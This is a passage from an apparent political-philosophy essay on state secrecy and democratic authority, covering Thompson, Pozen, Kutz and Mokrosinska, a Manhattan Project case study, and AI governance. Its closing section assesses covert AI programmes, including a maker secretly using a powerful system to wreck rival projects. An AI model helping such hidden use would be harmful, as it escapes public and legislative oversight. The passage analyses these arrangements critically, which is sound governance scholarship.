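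The existing first stage is weak. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that observers described some earlier limited notifications as oral and often cursory, with at most one or two senior staff members present besides the committee leaders. Pozen describes the Bush administration's attempts to stop the Gang of Eight from sharing what they heard with colleagues or cleared staff. A senator in that position has to evaluate an unfamiliar programme without her usual legal or technical advisers.

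Pozen's preferred reform is to let cleared staff attend. He would also consider rotating the members, so that they don't come to think like insiders, and making it easier for them to consult colleagues. Opponents reply that Congress leaks, but Pozen knows of no one, in or outside the Bush administration, who offered evidence for this.

These changes would help overseers ask better questions, but the public still couldn't see the answers. In *On the paradox of parliamentary control over services operating secretly*, Lena Ulbricht (2014) questions how much German proposals for more staff and expertise can help while parliamentary control itself remains secret.

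### A varied circle of people who know

In the example of the assassination plot, telling a few lawyers mattered more than telling many CIA officers. Pozen concludes that the people who know a secret should be varied, even if they are few. A secret that millions of citizens know nothing about is less objectionable if citizens have given many kinds of officials the job of evaluating it.

The Terrorist Surveillance Program had too little of this variety. For nearly two years, only one lawyer in the Justice Department office that gives the executive legal advice knew of the programme. The department refused to show its legal justification to the NSA, which ran the programme. Another lawyer might have found a mistake in the argument without revealing the programme to anyone outside the government.

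Some of the variety can come from within the executive. Intelligence agencies have used "red teams", staff whose job is to attack the prevailing interpretation of the evidence, and the State Department has a channel through which diplomats can dissent without fear of reprisal. Pozen thinks such checks can catch errors and lawbreaking but can't provide as much democratic legitimacy as Congress, which citizens elect.

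This answers part of Sagar's objection. It is harder to capture all of a lawyer, an inspector general and an opposition senator than any one of them, because they have different careers and loyalties. But citizens still have to trust that these people disagreed when they should have.

### Evidence that oversight works

Public rules can show that a check exists, but citizens need evidence to judge whether it works. Some secret reviews produce such evidence. Aftergood reports that between 1996 and 2012 the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel overturned agencies' classification decisions completely in 27 per cent of its cases and partly in another 41 per cent. He uses these figures against Sagar's doubts about reviews inside the executive. The figures show that a panel of insiders is willing to overrule other insiders, though they cover only decisions that somebody appealed and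 so don't measure how often agencies are wrong in general.

Legislative committees can't easily publish comparable figures on the operations they review while those operations are secret. The political scientist Michael Colaresi proposes tying oversight to delayed release, so that citizens eventually learn what both the overseers and the agency did. A senator would then have the same reason to be careful as the police commander whose files open in ten years. But this works only if the delay is short, and some operations will be too sensitive to disclose that soon.

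Statistics could appear much sooner. American law already requires the president to record which members of Congress received each finding and when. Congress could publish how many limited notices it received each year, how many stayed limited after 180 days, and how often a committee formally objected. Annual totals would rarely identify an operation. In a year with a single finding, even a total might reveal something, but Congress could then combine several years. If the committees had not objected once in ten years, voters could ask their members of Congress to explain why, though the lack of objections wouldn't prove that the committees had failed.

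## Whether authority depends on what citizens know

Later disclosure and oversight in secret are both ways of making up for what citizens don't know. Thompson thought something had to make up for it, because people can't authorize a policy they know nothing about. Christopher Kutz thinks secrecy damages a government's authority so badly that publicity about the decision to keep secrets may not repair it. Dorota Mokrosinska thinks a government can have full democratic authority for policies whose content its citizens don't know.

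### Kutz on secret law

Kutz set out his objection in *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009). In a passage that Mokrosinska quotes, he writes that without knowing what the state does he can't see himself as "in harmony or in dissonance with my polity". A citizen who opposes a public war still has a relation to it, because she can march against it, feel ashamed of it or vote for a party that promises to end it. She can do none of this about a war she has never heard of, so it is hard to see how the government could be acting on her will. Kutz also argues, more practically, that governments coordinate people by telling them what to do, and nobody can follow a hidden instruction.

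His objection is most persuasive when officials conceal the law itself. In June 2004 the *Washington Post* revealed a memorandum by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on the law. The Brennan Center's *The New Era of Secret Law* reports that the office had concluded that the laws against torture did not bind officials who interrogated suspected members of al-Qaida or the Taliban. Americans could read those laws and had good reason to think they settled the matter, but didn't know that their government interpreted them differently. The Brennan Center also reported that at least 74 of the office's opinions on national security from 2002 to 2009 were still secret, and that the United States had not published 42 per cent of its binding agreements with other countries.

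Most people don't know most of the law, though, and few would say that this deprives the state of its authority. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller pointed out that most modern law governs particular trades and activities, so it hardly matters if the average citizen doesn't know it. Nelson (2019), in *Secret Law Revisited*, distinguishes secret law from merely obscure law, which he argues isn't necessarily a problem. Kutz's argument is therefore better as a claim about what citizens are able to learn. A baker who has never read the fishing regulations can look them up, or rely on fishermen to complain about the bad ones, but nobody outside the government could look up the torture memorandum.

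Even this narrower argument is awkward for Thompson. Publicity about secrecy lets citizens authorise a rule that permits it, but not everything officials do under the rule. An American who knew that the CIA questioned prisoners in secret, and approved, had not taken a position on torture. Thompson could reply that officials should have described the practice more exactly. Officials can usually do this with law, because the meaning of a statute rarely depends on surprise. *Secret Law* (2018) proposes that American courts adopt a "clear statement" rule, under which they would not read legislation as permitting secret law unless Congress had plainly said so. Legislators who wanted secret law would then have to vote for it openly.

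### Content-independent authority

Mokrosinska replies that Kutz is wrong about what citizens authorize. She starts from the idea that political authority is content-independent, meaning that a decision binds people because of who made it and how, whatever its content. Thomas Hobbes described commands in roughly this way in the seventeenth century, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later named the idea.

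Traffic rules are a simple example. Drivers need everyone to keep to the same side of the road much more than they need that side to be the better one. If parliament chooses the left, a driver who thinks the right would be safer still has to keep left. The philosopher Thomas Christiano extends this to disagreements about justice. People can't live together if each acts on a private view of what justice requires, so he thinks they should accept a democratic assembly's decisions, even those they consider mistaken, because the assembly made them.

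In two essays of 2018, Mokrosinska uses this idea to defend state secrecy. Her argument has five steps:

1. A democratic state's decisions have authority because of how it makes them, and not because of what they say.
2. Citizens can therefore authorize a policy without judging its content. What they authorize is a set of rules under which officials make policy.
3. If citizens don't have to judge the content, they don't have to know it.
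4. It makes no difference why they don't know it. They may never have looked, or officials may have hidden it.
5. Citizens can therefore authorize a policy whose content officials conceal, provided that the policy stays within the limits of the state's authority and citizens can hold officials to account.

If she is right, a secret policy already has the authority that Thompson meant second-order publicity to supply. She calls publicity "redundant" for this purpose, though she thinks it helps with accountability.

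Mokrosinska also thinks that when a legislature legitimately forbids citizens to read classified files, they have a duty not to seek out or disclose the contents. The political scientists Bernard Manin, Adam Przeworski and Susan Stokes observed that elected officials are unusual agents, because they also rule the people they work for and decide what those people may know. A stockbroker, by contrast, can't forbid her client to read the accounts. In *State Secrecy and Democracy* (2023), Mokrosinska therefore treats secrecy as an exercise of democratic authority, whereas others have called it a justified suspension of that authority.

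### Whether the content is really irrelevant

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that citizens don't have to judge a policy's content to the claim that they don't have to know it. Mokrosinska holds that a democratic state's policies have authority only if they respect justice, equality and citizens' privacy, and only if officials follow the procedures that citizens have laid down, including the rules about what they may classify. But whether a policy violates privacy depends on what it says, so its authority depends partly on its content.

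Mokrosinska could answer that authority doesn't depend on who knows the content. Suppose a client lets her broker buy any shares except those of tobacco companies. The broker then has permission to buy shares in a railway but not in a tobacco company, whether or not the client ever hears about the purchase. So Mokrosinska is right that people can authorize something without knowing exactly what it is.

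Still, the client can no longer tell whether the broker obeyed her. Mokrosinska treats this as a problem of accountability, which she hopes later disclosure and oversight committees can solve. But in her essay on the right to know, she makes accountability a necessary condition of democratic authority. A policy would then have authority only if someone outside the executive knew its content and could check it, even if most citizens didn't know it.

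Overseers can check some limits more easily than others. Any accountant can recognize a tobacco company, but it was much less clear whether the NSA respected Americans' privacy when it collected their telephone records in bulk. A committee that approved the programme in secret would be deciding what the limit was as well as applying it. Mokrosinska says that citizens determine the limits, but to do so here, they would have had to know roughly what the agency was collecting.

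It is also hard to say where a secret policy gets its authority. Such a policy can't get it from coordinating people, as a traffic rule can, because people have to know about a rule to coordinate around it. Mokrosinska therefore has to rely on the fairness of the democratic procedure. But part of what makes a vote fair to the losers is that they can judge the result mistaken and campaign to reverse it, and citizens can't do either with a policy they don't know about.

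Her argument works best for details that clearly fall within limits the public has already debated, such as the location of an unmarked police car on a given morning, and much less well for a secret decision about what those limits are.

### Why deep secrets still have no authority

Mokrosinska defends only shallow secrets, which citizens know exist, and she has two reasons for excluding deep ones. The first draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that nobody can have authority over people they can't communicate with. This seems to support Kutz's point about hidden instructions. Mokrosinska replies that many secret policies aren't instructions to citizens. A plan for gathering foreign intelligence guides intelligence officers, who know about it, and a closed-door negotiation doesn't yet tell anyone what to do.

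However, the restriction on access is an instruction to citizens. By marking a file "classified", officials tell people to keep away from it. They can't give that instruction about a file whose existence they are hiding, so Mokrosinska concludes that the restriction on such a file has no authority. Her second reason is that citizens can demand scrutiny of a programme only if they know it exists.

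The second reason, the lack of accountability, is better. Officials who order a deep secret are instructing colleagues who already know about it and understand that they must say nothing. By Mokrosinska's own reasoning about foreign intelligence, such an order could be valid for them even if no one else knew of it. Her first argument shows only that the order doesn't bind outsiders. A journalist who came across a deep secret would have no duty to keep quiet, but it wouldn't follow that the officials had exceeded their authority. That conclusion does follow from the lack of accountability, because she makes accountability a condition of having authority.

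In her 2022 essay on necessity, Mokrosinska applies these limits to the CIA's prisons in Poland. She thinks the Polish government had no authority for its part in the programme, both because it kept the programme a deep secret and because the secrecy covered up violations of the prisoners' human rights.

Once Mokrosinska has excluded deep secrets, her conditions look a lot like Thompson's. Citizens must know that officials are withholding something, and must have set the rules for withholding it. They must also be able to call officials to account, and she suggests that second-order publicity could be a start. The two disagree mainly about the purpose of this publicity. Thompson thinks it helps citizens authorize the secret policy, while Mokrosinska thinks it helps them check that officials have stayed within the authority they already had.

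This disagreement can affect particular cases. If a parliament votes openly to conceal the price of school lunches, Thompson would object that the policy doesn't need secrecy. Mokrosinska's account doesn't require secrecy to be necessary, so the vote could be foolish and still have authority. Ministers who admit to a secret and follow the proper process, but never explain their reasons, fail Thompson's test immediately. Mokrosinska would let citizens demand the reasons, but the policy could have authority before they asked.

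She also inherits the problem of how detailed citizens' knowledge must be. In her example of a shallow secret, citizens know that the state runs military research programmes but don't know the content of a particular one. By that standard, very few weapons programmes would be deep secrets, yet she classes the Manhattan Project as one.

### Necessity and the moving threshold

Officials who keep deep secrets often say that they had no choice. In her 2022 essay, Mokrosinska traces this defence to the doctrine of reason of state, commonly associated with Niccolò Machiavelli, which allows rulers to break moral and legal rules when the state's vital interests require it. Its modern defenders try to reconcile it with democracy by arguing that a democracy's survival and its government's ability to act are themselves democratic goods, so a country that gives up some accountability to survive has only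 exchanged one democratic good for another. Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project in this way.

That exchange is hard to justify if citizens have a right to hold officials to account, because a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would do some good. Threshold deontology keeps this rule but makes an exception meant to prevent catastrophe: once respecting the right would do enough harm, the consequences decide. If the threshold were a thousand deaths, a government would have to disclose a programme when disclosure would cause 900 deaths, but could conceal it when disclosure would cause 1,100.

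The legal philosophers Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, writing about torture, ask why consequences should begin to determine right and wrong just because they have become larger. In the example, saving 900 lives doesn't weaken the duty to disclose at all, but saving 1,100 removes it. They also worry that permitting an act above the threshold makes people more likely to consider it below the threshold. An interrogator with a rule that allows torture in extreme cases will consider it in ordinary cases, when it shouldn't occur to him at all.

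Mokrosinska extends their argument to secrecy. She also warns that officials will keep lowering the threshold, and her 2022 essay gives an example of how emergency powers spread. After the 2015 attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris, the French government used powers that let the police search homes and impose house arrest without a judge's prior approval. It soon used them against climate activists too, because a United Nations summit was about to open in the city.

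Attitudes to secrecy may have shifted in a similar way. Fuller wrote in 1958 that a legislature might have to hide the details of a law funding research into a new weapon, calling this a "grim necessity". His view that only extreme circumstances justify such secrecy is hopelessly outdated, according to *The Many Faces of Secrecy*.

Harel and Sharon conclude that an emergency can make a wrongful act permissible, but that no rule can specify when. They treat each such act as a single exception that sets no precedent. They argue that if officials needed a rule to recognize an emergency, they would need another rule to know when that one applied, and so on for ever. But the same argument would imply that judges cannot use a general standard to recognize duress, and they already do so when they release people from contracts. Judges apply the standard using their judgement, and officials could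 apply a threshold for emergencies in the same way.

The worry about erosion is more serious, but it is a prediction about how officials behave, so safeguards can make it less likely to come true. A constitution could require a two-thirds vote to lower the threshold, or make emergency powers lapse after 60 days. A determined government could claim that the emergency overrides these safeguards too, as Tushnet warned, but it would at least have to break a public rule.

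Mokrosinska also uses the argument against Gutmann and Thompson, who would let citizens decide publicly whether secrecy is necessary. She replies that if no rule can capture necessity, citizens can't authorize officials to act on it, however long they debate. This objection seems mistaken for shallow secrets. A prisoner has a right not to be tortured whatever parliament decides, but Mokrosinska herself argues that legislation settles what the right to know covers. When a city council lets the police hide the positions of their unmarked cars because secrecy is necessary, it is deciding what drivers are entitled to know, not suspending anyone's rights in an emergency. Her objection is much stronger against officials who appeal to necessity to hide something that no public rule lets them hide.

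### Acting without authority and being vindicated

In 2018 Mokrosinska compared keeping a useful deep secret to breaking into someone's car to take an accident victim to hospital. She thought both might be justified, although the secret would still be undemocratic and the break-in still wrong. By 2022 she no longer thought necessity could justify such a secret, and had borrowed Owen's distinction between justification and vindication. Officials can justify an act with reasons that were available beforehand and didn't depend on how it turned out, but an act can be vindicated only afterwards.

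The break-in is a poor example of vindication, because anyone could explain beforehand that a life matters more than a car window. A better example is an official who secretly does something that no rule or principle allows, and turns out to have saved the country. Her act is vindicated if the community is glad, in the end, that she did it. It was still illegitimate, because she exceeded her democratic authority, and the good result doesn't give her that authority in retrospect.

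This lets citizens be grateful for one secret programme without giving later officials permission to start another. An official who expects people to vindicate her can't claim to be authorized, and if things go badly she is simply a wrongdoer. But vindication then depends a good deal on luck. Two officials might order the same risky sabotage on the same evidence, and one might destroy an enemy's weapons while the other hits a hospital. Only the first is likely to be vindicated, although neither decided better. People harmed by a successful programme may also regret it when the majority doesn't, and Mokrosinska doesn't explain whose regret counts.

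Her March 2026 essay for the Blog of the APA leaves open how a community should express its verdict. The legal system could exempt the official from punishment, for instance through a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, or the public could judge the act afterwards and excuse or even endorse it. The second option seems more democratic, because a prosecutor who quietly drops a case tells citizens nothing. Either way, somebody has to find out what the official did. A community can't decide that it has no regrets about a programme it has never heard of, so an official who wants its verdict has to keep records and eventually let people see them.

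Santoro and Kumar (2024), in *Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment*, would make this kind of examination a right. They argue that people who have a right are also entitled to know, as far as possible, about anything that might stop them enjoying it. Secrecy that interferes with a right is legitimate only if the person affected can assess the circumstances afterwards, and the government must justify what it did. If the police secretly tap a woman's telephone, for example, she must later be able to learn why. This view is stricter than Mokrosinska's in that she lets oversight committees do the checking for shallow secrets. It is also more generous, because later assessment can help make secrecy legitimate, which vindication never does.

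### What citizens would have accepted

Officials might try to predict the public's verdict and act on their prediction. They would then be relying on hypothetical consent, the idea that a policy is acceptable if people would have agreed to it if asked. Mokrosinska found a trace of this idea in Thompson's own argument.

Hypothetical consent is sometimes enough. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient assumes he would agree. She can't ask him, she knows nearly everyone wants to live, and he can complain when he wakes up. By contrast, officials with a secret programme have usually chosen not to ask citizens, who may disagree sharply about the programme and may never learn of it.

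As Pozen pointed out, a deep secret leaves officials with little evidence of what people would accept. People can't complain about a programme they haven't heard of, so a lack of complaints isn't evidence that they accept it. When citizens know that the police use undercover officers, however, they can write to newspapers, go to court or vote for candidates who promise to stop it. If they rarely do, and the legislature keeps renewing the law, the police have some reason to think that people accept the practice.

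Officials can ask colleagues who already know the secret, but those colleagues are likely to share their views. If 70 per cent of an agency's officers would favour a programme and only 30 per cent of the public would, an official who asks ten colleagues will probably find that about seven approve, and asking a hundred would only make her more confident of the wrong figure.

Keeping a secret deep can be evidence against consent. An official who believed that voters would accept a type of programme could often ask them about it without revealing any particular operation. If she conceals even the type, it may be because she suspects they would refuse. She may have a better reason, such as a new method that would fail if anyone knew it was possible. But then people have probably never discussed anything like it, so she can't infer much about their consent from their past opinions.

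Officials can also be wrong about whether a policy needs secrecy. In *Government in secret* (Los Angeles Times, 2008), the American senator Russ Feingold discusses another classified memorandum on torture. The official in charge of classification policy from 2002 to 2007 told a Senate hearing that classifying it showed "either profound ignorance of or deep contempt for" the standards. Feingold adds that nothing in it could have compromised national security. People outside the government could point out the mistake only once they could read the memorandum.

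## The Manhattan Project as a test case

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a strong example for defenders of deep secrecy, who think a democracy may sometimes hide a programme's existence from its citizens. The United States was fighting enemies who might have built the bomb first, the project succeeded, and the government announced the bomb on the day it was first used.

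### What the government hid

President Roosevelt approved the effort to develop an atomic bomb in October 1941, and the Army took over most of the work the following year. The project stayed secret from the public for almost four years, until President Truman announced on 6 August 1945 that an American aircraft had dropped one on Hiroshima. Truman said the project had cost two billion dollars, had employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction and still had more than 65,000 running its plants.

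Few Manhattan Project workers knew what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women adjusted dials on machines that enriched uranium, and many learned what the machines were for from the news about Hiroshima. Pozen argues that a deep secret conscripts citizens and taxpayers into supporting a policy without knowing it. His point applies even more directly to the women at Oak Ridge, who helped make a bomb without knowing it.

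Congress paid for the project, but most members did not know it. The first money came from funds that Roosevelt controlled. Later the War Department put much larger sums into the Army's budget under broad headings such as "Expediting Production". In February 1944, with the main plants already under construction, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and his colleagues told three House leaders about the bomb so that the leaders would get the next request through without questions. Four senators were told in June.

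These seven had a role similar to that of today's Gang of Eight, except that no law entitled them to be told anything. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, which reports an interview with the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes the project as hidden from congressional oversight. That is broadly right, although five members of the House Appropriations Committee toured Oak Ridge in May 1945 after one of them threatened to question the spending in public.

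Truman had come close to finding out about the project in 1943, when, as a senator investigating waste in war contracts, he asked about a huge plant in Washington state. Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and he agreed. He heard enough to tell a friend that the plant was for a secret weapon, but nobody briefed him when he became vice president in January 1945. Stimson mentioned the project to him on the evening Roosevelt died, 12 April, and explained it fully 13 days later.

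Officials also lied. After people far away saw the flash from the first bomb test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the Army announced that an ammunition store had exploded.

### Thompson's test before and after Hiroshima

Pozen points out that whether the bomb was a deep secret depends on how one describes it. Everyone expected a country at war to develop weapons in secret, but hardly anyone could have expected a nuclear weapon. Describing the project only as secret weapons development would make the secret shallow, but it would leave out what citizens were most likely to argue about, that the bomb could destroy a city and might start an arms race.

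At that level of detail, the wartime project fails every element of second-order publicity. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which replaced the wartime arrangements, does much better. The table also includes a time limit, although Thompson doesn't seem to require one.

| Element | The project before August 1945 | The 1946 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged secrecy | No. Officials hid the programme and used cover stories | Yes. The law names a category of secret information |
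| Public reasons | None for this programme | "Common defense and security", with few details |
| Known process | No. A few officials decided, under no published procedure | Yes. A civilian commission decides, and a committee of Congress oversees it |
| Time limit | None announced | None. Information stays secret until the commission releases it |

Roosevelt could have done somewhat better without mentioning uranium. For example, he could have asked Congress for a special weapons fund, said that its purpose had to stay secret until the end of the war, and proposed a small bipartisan committee to inspect the spending. This would have carried some risk, because Germany and Japan would have learned that the Americans were spending heavily on something new. But citizens would have known that there was a secret, who was checking it and roughly when they could expect an explanation.

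Citizens still couldn't have debated whether to build an atomic bomb, because they would have needed to know that scientists thought one was possible. That fact may have been the most valuable thing to hide from Germany, whose army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war. So there was probably no description that was both safe to publish and detailed enough for citizens to judge the project. Thompson's argument doesn't give officials permission to go ahead in such a case, so if they were right to do so, it was for some other reason.

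Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released a long account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. *The Manhattan Project and public communication* (2026), a post on a physics blog, notes that the account covered the project's origins and management as well as the essential science. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and can't meet that responsibility without information. But the Smyth Report left out most of what was known about the bomb's design, and it set a limit for scientists, who could discuss its contents and little else.

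Congress then spent months arguing in public about who should control atomic energy. The 1946 Act created a commission of five civilians and a joint committee of 18 legislators, whom the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". The Act defined "restricted data" to include all data on making or using atomic weapons, unless the commission decided that publishing them would do no harm. Such information is sometimes called "born secret" because it is restricted as soon as it exists, even if a private researcher thinks of it and no official has seen it. A 1954 law replaced the Act but kept the category.

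So the United States eventually had an open law about nuclear secrets, roughly the kind Thompson recommends. But wartime secrecy distorted the debate that produced it. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had secretly agreed at Quebec in 1943 to share atomic research and not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Most legislators didn't know this when they passed the Act, which cut off most of the sharing. Members of the new joint committee learned about the agreement in 1947. An open vote on secrecy is less valuable if officials are still hiding relevant facts.

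### Schoenfeld's defence and Fuller's exception

Gabriel Schoenfeld (*Necessary Secrets*, 2010) thinks the wartime secrecy was legitimate. As Mokrosinska reports his argument, he calls self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance" and holds that, because officials considered the bomb necessary for the survival of American democracy, what it achieved made up for the loss of accountability.

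On Mokrosinska's account, the project's success could at most vindicate it. She and Schoenfeld could therefore agree that Roosevelt should have built the bomb in secret, but they would still disagree about whether Americans had in any sense authorized him to do it. Mokrosinska seems right about authorization, because saving a democracy is a very good reason for an action but doesn't make the action its citizens' decision.

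Schoenfeld's argument also has a problem on its own terms, because the danger changed. In 1942 it was reasonable to fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, after hearing that Germany had given up on building its own. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and by then Japan could not threaten the survival of the United States.

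The project stayed secret for reasons other than the one Schoenfeld gives. According to the description of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, officials came to worry that an early announcement would reduce the bomb's psychological effect on the Japanese and might endanger the project. These may have been good reasons, since a quicker end to the war would save many lives. But a few officials had replaced one justification with another, and nobody outside their circle could ask whether the new one was strong enough. Mokrosinska's warning about thresholds that keep moving fits this case rather well.

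Lon Fuller's exception for weapons research doesn't fit the Manhattan Project, although *The Many Faces of Secrecy* suggests that he may have had the project in mind. Fuller was describing a legislature that hides the details of its own law from the public, and in 1944 most legislators didn't know the details themselves. His exception would cover a secret appropriation that Congress had knowingly approved, but he regretted even that, because it protects the government from criticism.

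### Pozen's five conditions

Pozen thinks no deep secret is fully democratic, but he lists five conditions that make one less objectionable. He offers them as rules of thumb and doesn't apply them to the bomb.

The Manhattan Project only partly meets the condition that officials should have clear legal authority to act in the area. Roosevelt was commander in chief in a war that Congress had declared, and Congress had voted money for military production in very broad terms. But no statute mentioned atomic weapons, and a broad budget heading is weak evidence that Congress approved the project if officials chose that heading to stop legislators from asking questions.

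The Manhattan Project clearly meets the second condition, that there should be a crisis. The third is that the policy's aims should be narrow and uncontroversial. Building a bomb before Hitler did was a fairly narrow aim, and few Americans would have opposed it. Destroying a Japanese city was a different aim, and people inside the project disagreed about it.

The fourth condition is that disclosure would do severe harm. The best evidence for this comes from before the project began, when physicists in the United States were censoring themselves. A history of classification cited by Mark and Scher (2025) in *Governing AI R&D* describes how American scientists withheld a paper whose measurements showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.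 Publishing one number might have corrected their error. This is a good argument for hiding technical results, but a weaker one for hiding the existence of a weapons programme from Congress.

Finally, officials should acknowledge what they did as fully, broadly and quickly as possible. The Manhattan Project's officials acknowledged the bomb within hours of its use and published the Smyth Report within a week, but they were much less open about other parts of the work. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body absorbs and excretes it. In 1947 a commission official barred the release of any document on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The public didn't learn most of the patients' names until the 1990s. The project's secrecy let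 officials hide things that had nothing to do with winning the war, even though they disclosed the bomb itself.

When officials can't tell the public in advance, Pozen recommends telling the next widest feasible group, starting with the other branches of government. The treatment of Congress is hard to excuse by this standard. The seven leaders apparently kept the secret, which suggests that Stimson could have told them, or a committee, well before 1944.

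### Building the bomb and using it

The arguments for building the bomb secretly don't automatically apply to the decision to drop it on a city. In May 1945 Stimson set up the eight-member Interim Committee to advise on publicity, controls and postwar law. It also discussed how to use the bomb. Its members were officials and leaders of wartime research, and a panel of four physicists advised them. No sitting member of Congress was on the committee. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb on a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' houses, as soon as possible and without warning.

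Ten days later seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of many countries. They argued that a surprise attack would make it harder to prevent an arms race. They also doubted that Americans, if they knew what the bomb could do, would approve of their country being the first to use such a weapon on civilians.

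The panel of physicists considered a demonstration but could think of none likely to end the war. Ralph Bard, the Navy's member of the committee, later wrote that the United States should give Japan a few days' warning. The deliberation, though secret, therefore included the main alternative and at least one dissenter.

The physicist Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, had less success with a petition of 17 July. He and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. They sent it through official channels, and it reached Stimson's office on 1 August. There is no evidence that Truman saw it before Hiroshima. When Szilard wanted to publish it a few weeks later, the Army classified it, although it was a moral argument that would not have helped anyone build a bomb.

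Scientists outside Szilard's group also had doubts. In July the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists. Only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, while 46 per cent preferred a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26 per cent preferred a demonstration in the United States. The phrase "military demonstration" is ambiguous, and some people later took it to mean an attack like the one on Hiroshima. But the poll shows that people who knew about the bomb disagreed about how to use it, and the Interim Committee gave that disagreement little weight.

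Officials who meet in private can usually admit that they are meeting. The Interim Committee is a partial exception, because explaining its purpose would have revealed the bomb. That is a reason for not announcing it to the public, but not for leaving out Congress or letting the Army decide how quickly a petition reached the president.

A defender could reply that the public had already accepted the bombing of cities. In March 1945 American aircraft burned down a large part of Tokyo, killing perhaps 100,000 people, and newspapers reported the raid without much protest. In a Gallup poll taken in August, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. This is fairly good evidence that voters would have supported using the bomb to end the war. It is weaker evidence that they would have rejected a demonstration or a warning, because the pollsters asked after the bombs had fallen and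 Japan was surrendering, and few people then knew about the alternatives. In any case, Truman couldn't have relied on an August poll in July, and nothing published afterwards could help the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, well over 100,000 of whom had died by the end of the year.

### What writers on AI take from the case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that search nuclear history for lessons about AI. A commission that advises Congress on China also drew the comparison in 2024, when it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches human abilities in all areas, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

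Researchers disagree about what the project shows about secrecy. Katja Grace found that Szilard's attempts to persuade physicists not to publish fission research had limited or ambiguous success. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organization's ability to deliberate and the trust that rivals need to cooperate. They partly blame excessive secrecy for the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The delayed petition and the ignorance about the Quebec agreement fit their point about deliberation, since in both cases secrecy kept relevant information from decision-makers.

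Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. But they acknowledge that American courts presume it is unconstitutional to forbid publication in advance unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They also note that the basic science behind the bomb had been public for decades. But building a bomb required enormous infrastructure, which the government could supply and guard.

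Hatz collects objections to the comparison. Critics point out that a nuclear weapon is a single military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that private companies do much of the research, that the results are digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about the dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a policy doesn't transfer, because we learn something by finding out why. One difference that matters particularly for Thompson's test is that using an atomic bomb would reveal that it existed, so the biggest secret of the Manhattan Project was bound to end if the weapon was used. A government could use a powerful AI system for years without the public noticing.

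The philosopher Toby Ord takes Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project as evidence that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. A project therefore couldn't count on a long lead in which to make its system safe.

Soviet spying also weakens the case for keeping citizens ignorant. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin had known about the project for longer than Truman had. The secret did hold against Germany and Japan, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later testified that he had regarded the Soviet Union as the enemy from about two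 weeks after he took charge. The Soviet Union learned of the project while American voters and most of Congress still knew nothing about it. Officials who say citizens can't be told about a programme because a rival would find out should therefore have to show some evidence that the rival doesn't already know.

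## Which forms of AI secrecy could meet the test

A government that wanted to build very powerful AI could avoid the Manhattan Project's most basic failure under Thompson's test by announcing that the effort exists. But companies keep secrets about AI too, and either a government or a company could hide what it does with a system after building it. Four arrangements differ enough to need separate verdicts:

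1. A declared national project. The government announces that it is building advanced AI and classifies the details.
2. An unacknowledged government programme. Officials hide the whole effort, as they hid the atomic bomb.
3. A company's undisclosed internal models. A company trains a model, uses it for its own work and tells nobody outside that it exists.
4. The hidden use of a finished system. Whoever built a very powerful system secretly uses it to change the world as they think best, for example by wrecking every rival project.

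The last three are covert AI programmes, meaning efforts to build or use very powerful AI whose existence, aims or results someone deliberately hides from the public. A declared project is covert only if the government hides its aims or results.

The scores below reflect the laws and proposals of December 2026. The first three columns are the elements of second-order publicity, and the last two are additional safeguards.

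| Arrangement | Existence | Reasons | Process | Time limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared national project | Yes | Partly. Officials explain the project better than the secrecy | Yes, if Congress sets it up by law | Partly. Classified records have release dates, but agencies can extend them | Partly. One plan has an expert board and audits |
| Unacknowledged government programme | No | No | No | Only on paper, since nobody outside knows what to ask for | A few legislators at best |
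| Company's undisclosed internal models | No | Only general ones, such as trade secrecy | Partly. Large companies publish their safety rules | None | Partly. California receives confidential risk summaries |
| Hidden use of a finished system | No | No | No. The maker decides alone | None | None |

### Declared national projects

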